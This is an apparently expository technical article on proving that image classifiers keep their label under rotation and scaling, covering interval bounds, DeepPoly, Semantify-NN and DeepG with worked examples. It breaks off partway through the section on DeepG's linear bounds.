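# Certifying neural-network robustness to image rotation and scaling with convex relaxations

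## What must be proved when an image is rotated or scaled

Geometric robustness certification is a part of neural-network verification. It aims to prove, for one image at a time, that a classifier gives the right label under every rotation, change of scale or similar movement within stated limits. An image classifier computes a score for each class from the pixel values, and the class with the highest score is the label. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, with weights learned from example images. Because nobody writes the rule that leads from pixels to label, nobody can check in the code whether a tilt of five degrees will change the label. This matters most when safety decisions depend on camera images. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), a team at Airbus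 and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that find the runway for landing aircraft.

Small movements of an image have long been known to cause classification errors. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured this on ordinary classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They rotated each test image to 31 evenly spaced angles between −30° and 30°, and counted it as correct only if the classifier got all 31 right. Accuracy fell from 99% to 71% on MNIST, from 93% to 25% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 45% on ImageNet. When they also allowed shifts of about a tenth of the image's width, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 3%. With one random rotation per image, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 75%, so an average-case test would have missed most of the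 problem. With a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, CIFAR-10 accuracy under rotation was 12%, so lost corners do not explain the drop.

Training on rotated and shifted images raised accuracy under the same 31 angles to 76% on CIFAR-10 but barely helped on ImageNet, where accuracy was 47%. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts did better, reaching 82% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on ImageNet. Large pretrained models still have this weakness. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), a later study of one-pixel shifts, the most accurate model tested, DINOv2, was robust to the study's adversary on fewer than 63% of images.

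### Why a list of angles is not a proof

The 25% on CIFAR-10 is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, because a finer grid of angles could only lower it. An image classified correctly at all 31 angles may still be misclassified at an angle between them, such as 7.3°. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that fool ImageNet classifiers and found them scattered, with correct answers in between, so a grid can miss them. Searching for a bad angle by following the slope of the classifier's loss also works poorly, because the loss has many low peaks where the search gets stuck. On CIFAR-10, for rotations and shifts together, 200 steps of this search left accuracy at 63%, while the plain grid brought it to 3%.

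Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, checked every case for a simpler kind of rotation, in which their system, VeriVis, rounds coordinates to whole pixels. As the angle grows, a pixel's position moves along a circle, and its rounded position changes only where the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. The image stays the same between crossings, so VeriVis collects the crossing angles of all pixels and runs the classifier once for each. For an image of 299 × 299 pixels and rotations of up to 2° either way, there are at most 95,496 such angles. The method guarantees its result for every angle in the range and doesn't need access to the network's weights.

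Brute-force enumeration works only because of the rounding. Image software commonly blends neighbouring pixels instead, which looks better, but then even the slightest change of angle can change the picture. In 2019, Balunović, Baader and colleagues noted in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* that the set of images then becomes uncountable, so enumeration is no longer possible. A proof must instead cover whole ranges of angles at once, which requires a formula for each pixel.

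### The value of one pixel

The transformation parameter κ is the number or numbers that fix the transformation (written θ for a single angle and λ for a scale factor). The *pixel function* gives the value of one pixel of the transformed image as a function of κ. The origin is at the centre of the image, the y axis points upward, and pixel centres are one unit apart. To find the value at position $(x,y)$, we find the point of the original image that lands on $(x,y)$, read off a value there, and adjust contrast and brightness if the transformation includes them. Working backwards in this way gives every pixel of the new image exactly one value, whereas moving the original pixels forward would leave gaps.

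The point that lands on $(x,y)$ is its *preimage*. For a counterclockwise rotation by θ and an enlargement by λ, the inverse formulas are

$$R_\theta^{-1}(x,y) = (x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta,\; -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta), \qquad S_\lambda^{-1}(x,y) = (x/\lambda,\; y/\lambda).$$

The preimage rarely falls on a pixel centre. *Bilinear interpolation* supplies a value as a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. With $q_{k,l}$ for the original value at $(k,l)$,

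$$I(u,v) = \sum_{k,l} q_{k,l}\,\max(0,\,1-|u-k|)\,\max(0,\,1-|v-l|).$$

The sum runs over the whole image, but at most four terms are nonzero. The full pixel function is $\alpha\, I(T^{-1}(x,y)) + \beta$, where $T$ is the rotation, scaling or other movement, $\alpha$ is a contrast factor and $\beta$ is a brightness offset. If contrast and brightness don't change, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

Rotating the image clockwise by 10° (θ = −10°) gives the pixel at (4, 0) the preimage (4 cos 10°, 4 sin 10°), or about (3.94, 0.69). The preimage's four neighbours contribute as follows.

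| Neighbour | Original value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.2 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| (4, 0) | 0.8 | 0.287 | 0.229 |
| (3, 1) | 0.4 | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| (4, 1) | 1.0 | 0.652 | 0.652 |

The new value is about 0.90, up from 0.8. If we instead enlarge the image by a factor of 1.1, the preimage is (3.64, 0), on the line between (3, 0) and (4, 0). The value is then 0.36 × 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.8, or about 0.58.

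If φ is the clockwise angle and the preimage stays in the same interpolation cell (the square between those four pixel centres), the pixel function for these values simplifies to the curve $-1.6 + 2.4\cos\varphi + 0.8\sin\varphi$. At 5° the curve gives 0.861, about 0.01 above the straight line joining its values at 0° and 10°, which gives 0.851. The line therefore fails as an upper bound, even though it is exact at both sampled angles. Under scaling, the value is $-1.6 + 2.4/\lambda$ for λ between 1 and 4/3, and this curve bends the other way.

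At about 14.5° the preimage rises past y = 1 and enters the next cell, where two new pixels affect the interpolated value. The value stays continuous at the crossing, but its slope can change abruptly, forming a kink. If the pixels at (3, 2) and (4, 2) are black, with value 0, the value rises by 0.003 per degree just before the crossing and falls by 0.07 per degree just after it. Pixels farther from the centre reach such kinks at smaller angles. For the pixel at (14, 0), near the edge of an MNIST-sized image, the first comes at about 4.1°. At zero rotation every preimage is a pixel centre, where four cells meet, so there is usually a kink at the unrotated image too.

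### Why a ball of pixel changes is the wrong set

Most verification research instead concerns the $\ell_\infty$ ball, which contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some ε. Including all the rotated or enlarged images in such a ball would require a large ε. The enlargement by 1.1 changed the pixel at (4, 0) by 0.22, or about 56 of the 255 steps of an ordinary image file, so ε would have to be at least that. CIFAR-10 benchmarks for verifiers use radii such as 2/255 and 8/255. A ball of radius 56/255 contains every image in which each pixel has changed independently by up to 0.22, and many of those are images of noise on which a classifier could reasonably fail. The enlarged images form only a curve inside that ball, because a single parameter determines how all the pixels change.

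Robustness inside small balls does not carry over to rotation either. When Engstrom and colleagues tested their 31 angles on CIFAR-10, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes scored 21%, slightly below the ordinary network's 25%.

### A proof in two stages

The usual proof starts by building a *relaxation*: a simpler, usually convex, set that contains every image the transformation can produce, and others besides. A verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network gives the right label on every input in a set, then works on the relaxation. In the form that Cohen and colleagues use, the relaxation limits each pixel value $x_i$ by two linear functions of the angle,

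$$\underline{a}_i\,\theta + \underline{b}_i \;\le\; x_i \;\le\; \overline{a}_i\,\theta + \overline{b}_i \qquad \text{for all } \theta \text{ in the parameter range.}$$

With both slopes at zero these *linear bounds* become *interval bounds*, one constant lower and one constant upper limit per pixel.

The pixel at (4, 0) shows how linear bounds differ from intervals. For clockwise rotations from 0° to 10°, its interval runs from 0.80 to 0.90. The curve arches upward over that range, so the chord between its ends is a valid lower bound and the tangent at 5° is a valid upper bound. These two lines are less than 0.01 apart at every angle in the range. Intervals allow each pixel to take any value in its range independently of the others, while linear bounds tie all pixels to the same angle. The lines were easy to find here because the whole range lies in one cell. In general, the curve has kinks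 and bends upward in some places and downward in others, so a system has to find good lines by other means, such as sampling the curve and then correcting for what the samples missed.

Let $f_c$ be the score of the right class and $f_i$ the score of any other. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) pose the remaining problem as finding the smallest value of $f_c - f_i$ over the set, for each wrong class $i$. If all these minima are positive, the label never changes. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so verifiers usually compute a lower bound instead. A positive bound completes the proof. A negative one leaves the case undecided, because the network may really fail at some angle, the verifier's arithmetic may be too coarse, or the negative value may come from images in the relaxation that no rotation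 produces.

### Carrying bounds through the network

*Bound propagation* gives such a lower bound with the least computation. A network alternates between affine layers (weighted sums plus constants) and activation functions, most commonly the ReLU, $y = \max(0, x)$. Affine layers are easy to bound. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight.

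A ReLU is easy too if the sign of its input is certain, since then $y$ equals $x$ or 0. The difficulty starts when the input lies between a negative $l$ and a positive $u$. The graph of the ReLU then has a bend, and the smallest convex set around it is a triangle:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, built the verifier DeepPoly on a slightly looser shape. DeepPoly keeps only one of the two lower limits, whichever encloses less area, because keeping both for each neuron would make the number of limits multiply as the analysis moves through the layers. Their example is a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$ and $x_4 = x_1 - x_2$, both between −2 and 2. ReLUs turn these into $x_5$ and $x_6$, and the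 next layer computes $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$.

How large can $x_7$ get? Each ReLU output is at most 2, so adding the intervals gives 4. *Back-substitution* does better by keeping the formulas. The triangle gives $x_5 \le 0.5x_3 + 1$ and $x_6 \le 0.5x_4 + 1$, and hence

$$x_7 \le 0.5x_3 + 0.5x_4 + 2 = 0.5(x_1+x_2) + 0.5(x_1-x_2) + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The input $x_2$ has cancelled. Adding intervals cannot capture this because it treats $x_3$ and $x_4$ as independent, although both are computed from the same two inputs. When the pixels have linear bounds in θ, the substitution can continue from the pixels to the angle, so that terms from different pixels can also cancel.

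### Complete and incomplete verifiers

The true maximum of $x_7$ is 2. Back-substitution missed it because of the slack in the two triangles, which splitting into cases removes. If $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both positive, $x_7$ is exactly $2x_1$. If only $x_3$ is positive, it is $x_1 + x_2$; if only $x_4$ is, it is $x_1 - x_2$; and otherwise it is 0. None of these exceeds 2. *Branch and bound* works this way, splitting the problem where the bound is too weak, bounding each part again, and stopping once every part passes. A mixed-integer program encodes the same cases with a binary variable for each undecided ReLU, and a general solver searches them. Both methods are *complete* for ReLU networks, meaning that with enough time and exact arithmetic they return a proof or a counterexample. One pass of bound propagation is *incomplete*, since it can end with no answer. Complete methods may have to check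 many cases, because the number can double with each undecided ReLU.

A verifier is complete only with respect to the set of inputs it receives. If that set is a relaxation of the rotated images, a complete verifier may return a counterexample that is not a rotated image, which leaves open whether the network is robust to rotation. A better verifier cannot solve this problem, because it comes from the looseness of the relaxation.

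VNN-COMP is an annual competition that compares neural-network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked α,β-CROWN first. This verifier combines linear bound propagation, run on a GPU (a graphics processor that does many calculations in parallel), with branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers had an AI coding assistant write over two months, came second. A deliberately simple entry, which ran a quick search for counterexamples and then incomplete bound propagation, solved 1,551 problems, only 544 of them with a proof. These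 results somewhat understate what simple methods can do, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed the cases that plain bound propagation could already prove.

Complete verification still runs out of time on hard cases. Ladner and colleagues describe a trial of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six networks trained with certification in mind. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, 5% were unfinished overall and 14% for one network. All of these were $\ell_\infty$ problems. Moved images play a small part in the competition, and in MetaRoom, a benchmark based on tiny camera movements, verifiers receive a separate interval for each pixel.

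### Soundness, splitting and the certified rate

A bound is *sound* if it never leaves out a possible image, and a verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe case safe. The proof needs both to be sound. The chord that passed below the curve at 5° would be an unsound upper bound, and any conclusion a verifier drew from it would prove nothing about rotation. Rounding in computer arithmetic is a subtler source of error. Singh and colleagues point out that two earlier verifiers were unsound for floating-point numbers, and they designed DeepPoly to allow for the rounding. Verifiers can also have bugs. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, yet eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 had at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which had one.

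*Splitting* means dividing the parameter range into smaller pieces and certifying each separately. Singh and colleagues needed it for their rotation proofs because a direct enclosure of the full range was too loose. One might cover −30° to 30° with sixty one-degree pieces, building a relaxation and running the verifier for each. The image is certified only if all sixty runs succeed. Since the pieces cover the whole range, the result is a proof for every angle in it, unlike a test at sixty angles. Within a short piece the pixel functions are nearly straight, so even crude bounds fit well. Splitting can therefore make up for a poor relaxation, but the computation grows with the number of pieces. It grows faster with two parameters, since ten pieces along each make a hundred. Comparing two relaxations is not very informative without knowing how finely each method split the range.

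Papers usually report results as a *certified rate*, the share of test images for which the guarantee was proved, but they use different denominators. Balunović and colleagues count only the images that the network classifies correctly before any transformation. Cohen and colleagues divide by all test images, so errors on the original images count as failures and the rate cannot exceed the network's ordinary accuracy. The choice makes little difference on MNIST. For rotations of up to 30° either way, the method of Batten and colleagues certified 91 of 100 images, of which the network classified 98 correctly, so the rate is 91% or 93%. The difference is much larger on CIFAR-10. For rotations of up to 10°, Balunović and colleagues reported 87.8% for their system DeepG, while Cohen and colleagues reran DeepG on their first hundred test images and reported 65%. The network classified 74 of those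 images correctly before rotation, and dividing by 74 instead of 100 gives 87.8%.

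## Interval bounds and bounds on one operation at a time

Interval bounds, which together form a box in the space of images, are the easiest relaxation to compute. In 2019, Singh and colleagues used boxes in what they believed was the first proof that a network withstands rotations with interpolation. Their method follows the steps of an image-rotation program but computes a range of values at each step instead of a single number.

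### From a range of angles to a range of pixel values

In interval arithmetic, the sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends. The range of a sine or cosine runs from the smallest to the largest of its values at the two ends of the angle range and at any turning points in between.

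For the same pixel at (4, 0) and clockwise rotations from 0° to 10°, the cosine lies between 0.985 and 1 and the sine between 0 and 0.174. The preimage $(u, v)$ therefore has $u$ between 3.939 and 4 and $v$ between 0 and 0.695. Bilinear interpolation gives the neighbour at (4, 0) the weight $(u-3)(1-v)$, which interval arithmetic bounds between 0.939 × 0.305 ≈ 0.286 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the other three weights the same way.

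| Neighbour | Original value | Range of the weight | Range of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.2 | 0 to 0.061 | 0 to 0.012 |
| (4, 0) | 0.8 | 0.287 to 1 | 0.229 to 0.800 |
| (3, 1) | 0.4 | 0 to 0.042 | 0 to 0.017 |
| (4, 1) | 1.0 | 0 to 0.695 | 0 to 0.695 |

Adding the products gives a range of 0.23 to 1.52, while the true value only rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The upper bound combines the weight of (4, 0) at 0° with the weight of (4, 1) at 10°. No single angle gives both, and the four weights in that combination add up to 1.8 instead of 1.

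Singh and colleagues tighten the interval range by intersecting it with the range of the neighbours' values, here 0.2 to 1.0. An interpolated value cannot leave that range because it is an average. The intersection is 0.23 to 1.0. If the preimage may lie in more than one interpolation cell, they bound the value for each cell separately, restricting the coordinates to that cell, and take the smallest range that covers every case. They also split the angle range into parts. With ten parts of one degree each, the ranges for the pixel at (4, 0) together span 0.74 to 0.97, which is about twice the true width. Without splitting, the range was seven and a half times the true width.

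Their rotation program does not actually use bilinear interpolation. It weights each original pixel by its straight-line distance $d_{k,l}(\theta)$ from the preimage and then divides by the sum of the weights:

$$x'(\theta) = \sum_{k,l} m_{k,l}(\theta)\, q_{k,l}, \qquad m_{k,l}(\theta) = \frac{\max(0,\,1-d_{k,l}(\theta))}{\sum_{k',l'}\max(0,\,1-d_{k',l'}(\theta))}.$$

For the pixel at (4, 0) rotated by 10°, this gives 0.93, whereas bilinear interpolation gave 0.90. A certificate for one rule therefore does not cover the other, even for the same network and image.

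### One digit, turned through 110 degrees

The experiment used one MNIST image, a handwritten 3, and a small fully connected network with 610 hidden units in six layers. The goal was to prove that the network still recognises the 3 after any change of up to 0.001 to each pixel (about a quarter of one of the 255 brightness steps), followed by a rotation of the resulting image by any angle from −45° to 65°.

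Singh and colleagues divided the 110° at two levels. They cut the range into batches, and the verifier, DeepPoly, ran once for each batch. Within a batch they cut the range again, ran the interval analysis on every part, and merged the results into one box before passing it to DeepPoly. The second level is cheap because the network plays no role in it. They report four attempts:

| Batches | Parts per batch | Time for interval analysis | Time for DeepPoly | Proved? |
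|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | No |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | No |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | No |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | Yes |

In the successful attempt, each batch covers half a degree and each part less than two thousandths of a degree. The proof for one image therefore required 66,000 interval analyses and 220 verifier runs, which took eight minutes. This shows that such a proof is possible, but a test on one image and one network can't show how often the method would succeed.

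The two attempts in the middle of the table fail for different reasons. With 10,000 parts, each part covers about a hundredth of a degree, so the merged box is close to the smallest box that contains all the rotated images. The proof still fails, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the many images in the box that no rotation produces. With 220 batches of one part each, the angle ranges are short enough for a proof, as the last attempt confirms, but interval arithmetic over half a degree gives some pixels ranges that are too wide.

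### Exact intervals can still be too loose

Interval bounds lose precision in two ways. One loss builds up during the calculation, as in the table of weights, and splitting the range of angles into smaller parts removes it. The other remains even if every pixel's range is exact, because a box lets each pixel vary independently, although all the pixels depend on the same angle.

A made-up classifier with two pixels shows the second loss on its own. Let a parameter $t$ run from 0 to 1, let the pixels be $a = 0.5 + 0.4t$ and $b = 0.4 + 0.4t$, and let the right class win whenever $a - b$ is positive. The pixels brighten together, so $a - b$ is always 0.1 and the classifier is always right. The exact intervals are 0.5 to 0.9 for $a$ and 0.4 to 0.8 for $b$. A verifier that has only these intervals can conclude only that $a - b$ is at least $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$, so the proof fails. The intervals allow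 an image with $a$ at its darkest and $b$ at its brightest, which would require $t$ to be 0 and 1 at once.

Now replace the intervals by linear bounds that are deliberately a little wrong, off by 0.02 on each side. The verifier then knows that $a \ge 0.48 + 0.4t$ and $b \le 0.42 + 0.4t$. Subtracting gives

$$a - b \;\ge\; (0.48 + 0.4t) - (0.42 + 0.4t) \;=\; 0.06,$$

and the proof succeeds. The terms in $t$ cancel, and what is left of the error is the 0.04 from the two pixels together. Inexact linear bounds beat exact intervals here.

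Intervals can also certify this example if the range of $t$ is split into pieces. Over a piece of length $1/k$, each pixel changes by only $0.4/k$, and the guaranteed score is $0.1 - 0.4/k$. Four pieces give exactly 0, which is not enough, and five give 0.02. Intervals therefore need five verifier runs to certify what the tighter relaxation certifies in one.

The same arithmetic applies to a first layer with any number of input pixels. If pixel $i$ has weight $w_i$ and changes linearly by $s_i$ over the range, the weighted sum changes by $\left|\sum_i w_i s_i\right|$. With interval bounds, it can vary by $\sum_i |w_i|\,|s_i|$, which is larger when the terms $w_i s_i$ have mixed signs because the absolute values prevent them from cancelling. The difference can be large for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels.

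The individual changes $s_i$ can also be large. Batten and colleagues remark that even a small geometric transformation can produce large intervals. A rotation of 2° moves the preimage of a pixel at the edge of an MNIST image, fourteen pixels from the centre, by almost half a pixel. Where a black pixel borders a white one, that is enough to change the value by nearly half the full scale.

Intervals do take little computation to propagate through a network. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) used this in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, computing intervals on GPUs for very many pieces of the parameter range and training networks to suit them. For networks trained in other ways, the obvious remedy is to write the bounds as functions of the parameter.

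### Linear rules for sums and products

The rotation program is a chain of simple operations, so applying a rule for each operation in turn can give linear bounds for a pixel. Balunović and colleagues built such a method as a baseline for their system, DeepG. General polyhedra, which can record linear relations among all the quantities in a calculation, would in principle have been the strongest choice. But their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and every pixel adds a variable. Balunović and colleagues therefore kept DeepPoly's restriction to one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, and designed rules for addition and multiplication.

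Addition is no trouble, because adding the bounds of the two quantities gives bounds on their sum, and terms in the parameter can still cancel. A product of two varying quantities is harder because it is not linear. Suppose $p$ lies between $\underline p$ and $\overline p$, and $q$ between $\underline q$ and $\overline q$. The standard linear bounds for a product come from multiplying differences of known sign. Since $(p-\underline p)(q-\underline q)$ and $(\overline p-p)(q-\underline q)$ cannot be negative, expanding them gives

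$$pq \;\ge\; \underline q\,p + \underline p\,q - \underline p\,\underline q, \qquad pq \;\le\; \underline q\,p + \overline p\,q - \overline p\,\underline q.$$

The remaining pairs of differences give two more bounds, and a DeepPoly-style method keeps one lower and one upper bound. Substituting the linear bounds of $p$ and $q$ then gives a bound in terms of the parameter.

The weakness of a rule for products is that it must hold for every combination of $p$ and $q$ in their ranges, even those the transformation cannot produce. For example, shifting an image diagonally by a fraction $t$ of a pixel along both axes, with $t$ between 0 and 1, gives some pixel the preimage $(t, t)$. The weight of the neighbour at (1, 0) is then $t(1-t)$, which never exceeds 0.25. Interval arithmetic multiplies the ranges of $t$ and $1-t$, both 0 to 1, and returns 0 to 1. The product rule returns a lower bound of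 0 and an upper bound of either $t$ or $1-t$. Averaged over the range, the gap between the bounds is 1 for intervals and 0.5 for the product rule. Treating $t(1-t)$ as a single function allows the constant 0.25 as an upper bound, which reduces the gap to 0.25.

The slack from the separate products also adds up. Suppose all four neighbours are white, with value 1. The shifted pixel is then white for every $t$, because the four weights add up to 1. But bounding the four products separately and adding the results gives a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 2 at $t = 0.5$. Pixel values always lie between 0 and 1, so the bounds give no information at that point.

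Balunović and colleagues compared certified rates for interval bounds, their rules for bounding one operation at a time, and DeepG. DeepG treats the whole transformation as one function, fits linear bounds to samples of it, and then corrects those bounds.

| Transformation | Intervals | Rules for each operation | Whole transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
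| Scaling by up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shearing by up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

Keeping the parameter in the bounds raises the certification rate from 0% to between 12% and 23%. Treating the transformation as one function then multiplies that rate by three to six. The last two columns both use linear bounds, so the second gain comes from where those bounds are placed. The difference is large even for scaling by only 4%, where the rate is 23% with linear bounds on one operation at a time and 75% with linear bounds on the whole transformation.

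*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) also reports that applying general bound propagation to a geometric transformation can require an intractable amount of memory and give bounds too loose to be useful. Its method therefore first bounds the transformation with DeepG, then uses bound propagation only for the remaining steps.

Rules for single operations are sometimes the natural choice. *STR-Cert* (2024) certifies networks that read text in photographs, some of which begin by straightening the picture. The network computes the straightening from the picture itself, so when every pixel may change slightly, the preimages change too, and there is no single angle or scale factor to sample. *STR-Cert* uses DeepPoly's rules to bound the preimages. It then bounds each interpolation factor $\max(0, 1-|u-k|)$, a tent-shaped function made of four straight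 pieces, with lines that depend on how many pieces the range of $u$ covers. Rules for products and sums complete the bound for each pixel.

### Semantify-NN: the rotation as part of the network

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) propagates bounds through the transformation and the classifier together. If the steps of a transformation resemble those of a network, they can be added in front of the classifier as extra layers. The paper's system, Semantify-NN, fixes the image $x$ and writes the transformed image as a function $g_x$ of the transformation parameter $\theta$, such as a rotation angle. The combined network $f(g_x(\theta))$ takes only $\theta$ as input. A verifier built for small changes to pixels can then handle small changes to $\theta$ without a separate relaxation of the images.

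For rotation, the extra layers compute the distance-weighted formula above, except that Semantify-NN fills the area outside the image by extending its border. Each weight $m_{k,l}(\theta)$ acts as an activation function with the angle as its input, and the new pixel is the sum of these functions, each multiplied by an original pixel value. The verifier only needs a linear lower and upper bound for each $m_{k,l}$.

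Those bounds are loose over wide ranges of angles. An original pixel affects the new pixel only while the preimage is within a distance of 1. As the angle grows, the original pixel's weight rises from zero, possibly as far as 1, and then falls back to zero. For a pixel 14 units from the centre, this rise and fall is a spike that lasts at most about 8°. Over a much wider range, a linear upper bound on such a spike must stay high nearly everywhere, and a linear lower bound can hardly rise above zero. Over 60°, the preimage travels about 15 pixels and passes many original pixels, each with its own spike, and the slack in all their bounds adds up. Mohapatra and colleagues found the linear bounds very loose even over 2°. They estimate that MNIST and CIFAR-10 would need about 40,000 separate pieces for good results.

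### Splitting with and without extra verifier runs

To reduce computation, they introduced a second kind of splitting. The usual kind, *explicit* splitting, runs the full verifier on each piece. *Implicit* splitting divides a piece further into parts that share one run. For each neuron, the verifier computes the input range separately for every part, then takes the lowest lower end and the highest upper end over all parts. It builds one linear relaxation of the activation function from this merged range and repeats the procedure at the next layer. The verifier therefore performs the computationally intensive step, constructing the matrices that carry linear bounds through the network, once per piece instead of once per part.

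Semantify-NN's parts resemble the parts within a batch in DeepPoly's rotation proof. DeepPoly merges its parts into a box of pixel values before the network begins, whereas Semantify-NN keeps a separate range for each part throughout and shares only the relaxations among them.

Mohapatra and colleagues tested it by finding the largest angle they could certify for each of 200 random test images and averaging the results. They used two existing verifiers, CROWN for fully connected networks and CNN-Cert for convolutional ones. A grid search for misclassified angles gave an upper limit on what any method could certify. The third dataset, GTSRB, contains German traffic signs.

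| Network | No splitting | 10 implicit parts | 0.5° pieces with 100 parts each | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 2 × 1024 | 0.63° | 2.5° | 46.2° | 51.4° |
| Same, trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes | 1.38° | 2.9° | 45.5° | 46.0° |
| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet) | 0.17° | 0.65° | 43.3° | 48.0° |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 5 × 2048 | 0.006° | 0.033° | 14.8° | 37.5° |
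| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 5 × 10 | 0.008° | 0.042° | 10.7° | 30.8° |
| GTSRB, fully connected, 4 × 256 | 0.041° | 0.21° | 31.5° | 33.4° |

Without splitting, the certificates are useless, because a rotation of six thousandths of a degree would hardly change a pixel. With both kinds of splitting, the certified angles on MNIST and the traffic signs come close to the angles at which the grid search finds errors, so a better method could gain little there. On CIFAR-10, the certified angles are less than half of those from the grid search, and the true limits may lie anywhere in between. The figures are also somewhat more favorable than a certified rate would be, because each test only had to rule out one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier than ruling out all of them.

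Implicit splitting also has a limit, as a smaller test on ten MNIST images shows. With implicit parts 0.2° wide, the average certified angle was about 30° when each verifier run covered a 1° or 2° piece, but only 0.9° when it covered a 3° piece. Dividing the 3° pieces into 20 finer parts brought the average back to 30°. In 2° pieces, going from 15 parts to 20 changed nothing.

Mohapatra and colleagues offer a theorem as an explanation. If a verifier based on linear relaxation proves a set of images safe in one run, it has also proved every image in the set's convex hull safe, meaning every weighted average of its members. In their example, the pixel-by-pixel average of two images of a 3 looks like an 8, and a good classifier should label it an 8. A sound verifier of this kind therefore cannot certify both images as a 3 in one run, because it would also certify their average as a 3.

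The point also applies to convex relaxations other than Semantify-NN's. Any convex set that contains two images also contains their average, so even the tightest convex relaxation of a wide range of angles may include images that belong to another class. With better linear bounds, a proof needs fewer pieces, but a wide enough range must still be split.

### Colour changes, and the case against the rotation bounds

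Mohapatra and colleagues present two main advantages of Semantify-NN over earlier work. It can use existing verifiers that accept activation functions with custom linear bounds, and it covers non-geometric changes. They call it more general and more efficient than DeepG, which has to solve linear programs.

The claim of generality is strongest for colour. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, which they scale to run from 0 to 6. As it changes, the red, green and blue values each follow a line that is flat, slopes down, is flat again and slopes up. A few ReLUs reproduce such a line exactly. With $\sigma_i(h) = \max(0, h - i)$, the profile for red is

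$$1 - \sigma_1(h) + \sigma_2(h) + \sigma_4(h) - \sigma_5(h).$$

Changes of saturation, lightness, brightness and contrast also become small ReLU layers. These layers represent the changes exactly, so the only looseness in the bounds comes from the verifier's usual relaxation of each ReLU.

On a CIFAR-10 network with six fully connected layers of 2,048 units, the baseline gave the verifier a separate interval for each pixel and certified an average hue change of 0.028, less than 2° of the colour wheel. The extra layer raised this to 0.347, or 21°, without splitting. Explicit splitting raised it to 0.974, or 58°, compared with 1.456 from the grid search. Hue, like a rotation angle, is a single parameter that changes every pixel at once, so most of the twelvefold gain from the layer alone comes from keeping that parameter in the calculation.

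Later authors judge the method less favourably for rotation. Batten and colleagues write that, with standard verifiers, splitting the transformation into layers gives looser relaxations than treating it as a whole. Cohen and colleagues attribute the looseness to bounding each operator, such as the cosine or the maximum, on its own. This description is slightly rough, since Semantify-NN, by its own account, bounds a whole weight $m_{k,l}(\theta)$ at a time. But it still bounds the weights of neighbouring pixels separately and then adds the bounds, ignoring that the weights sum to exactly 1 at every angle, which causes the same loss of precision as in the example of the four white neighbours.

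Yang and colleagues compared their certified rates only with DeepG's because they consider Semantify-NN strictly less precise than DeepG. We cannot tell from the published numbers how large the difference is, because Mohapatra and colleagues report average angles for distance-weighted interpolation, while Balunović and colleagues report certified rates for bilinear interpolation on other networks. The comparison of 14% with 90% for small shifts is the closest to a direct test, but it concerns a different set of rules.

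Semantify-NN is more clearly limited in the range of transformations it covers. It handles shifts by whole pixels by enumerating them, which takes about a second per image. Yang and colleagues point out that rotation is the only transformation requiring interpolation that it covers, so it cannot certify robustness to scaling.

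## DeepG: linear bounds for the whole transformation

DeepG handles rotation, scaling, shearing, shifts and changes of brightness and contrast, alone or combined. To do this, Balunović and colleagues bound only the end result, looking for the best straight line below each pixel function and the best one above it.

### The best line under a curve

Let $p(\kappa)$ be the pixel function and $h$ the box of parameter values, which for a single angle is just an interval. If the user splits the parameter range, $h$ is one piece of it. A lower bound $w\cdot\kappa + b$ is sound if it stays at or below $p(\kappa)$ for every κ in $h$. Many lines do, and DeepG aims for the one with the smallest average gap,

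$$L(w,b) = \frac{1}{V}\int_{h}\bigl(p(\kappa) - (w\cdot\kappa + b)\bigr)\,d\kappa,$$

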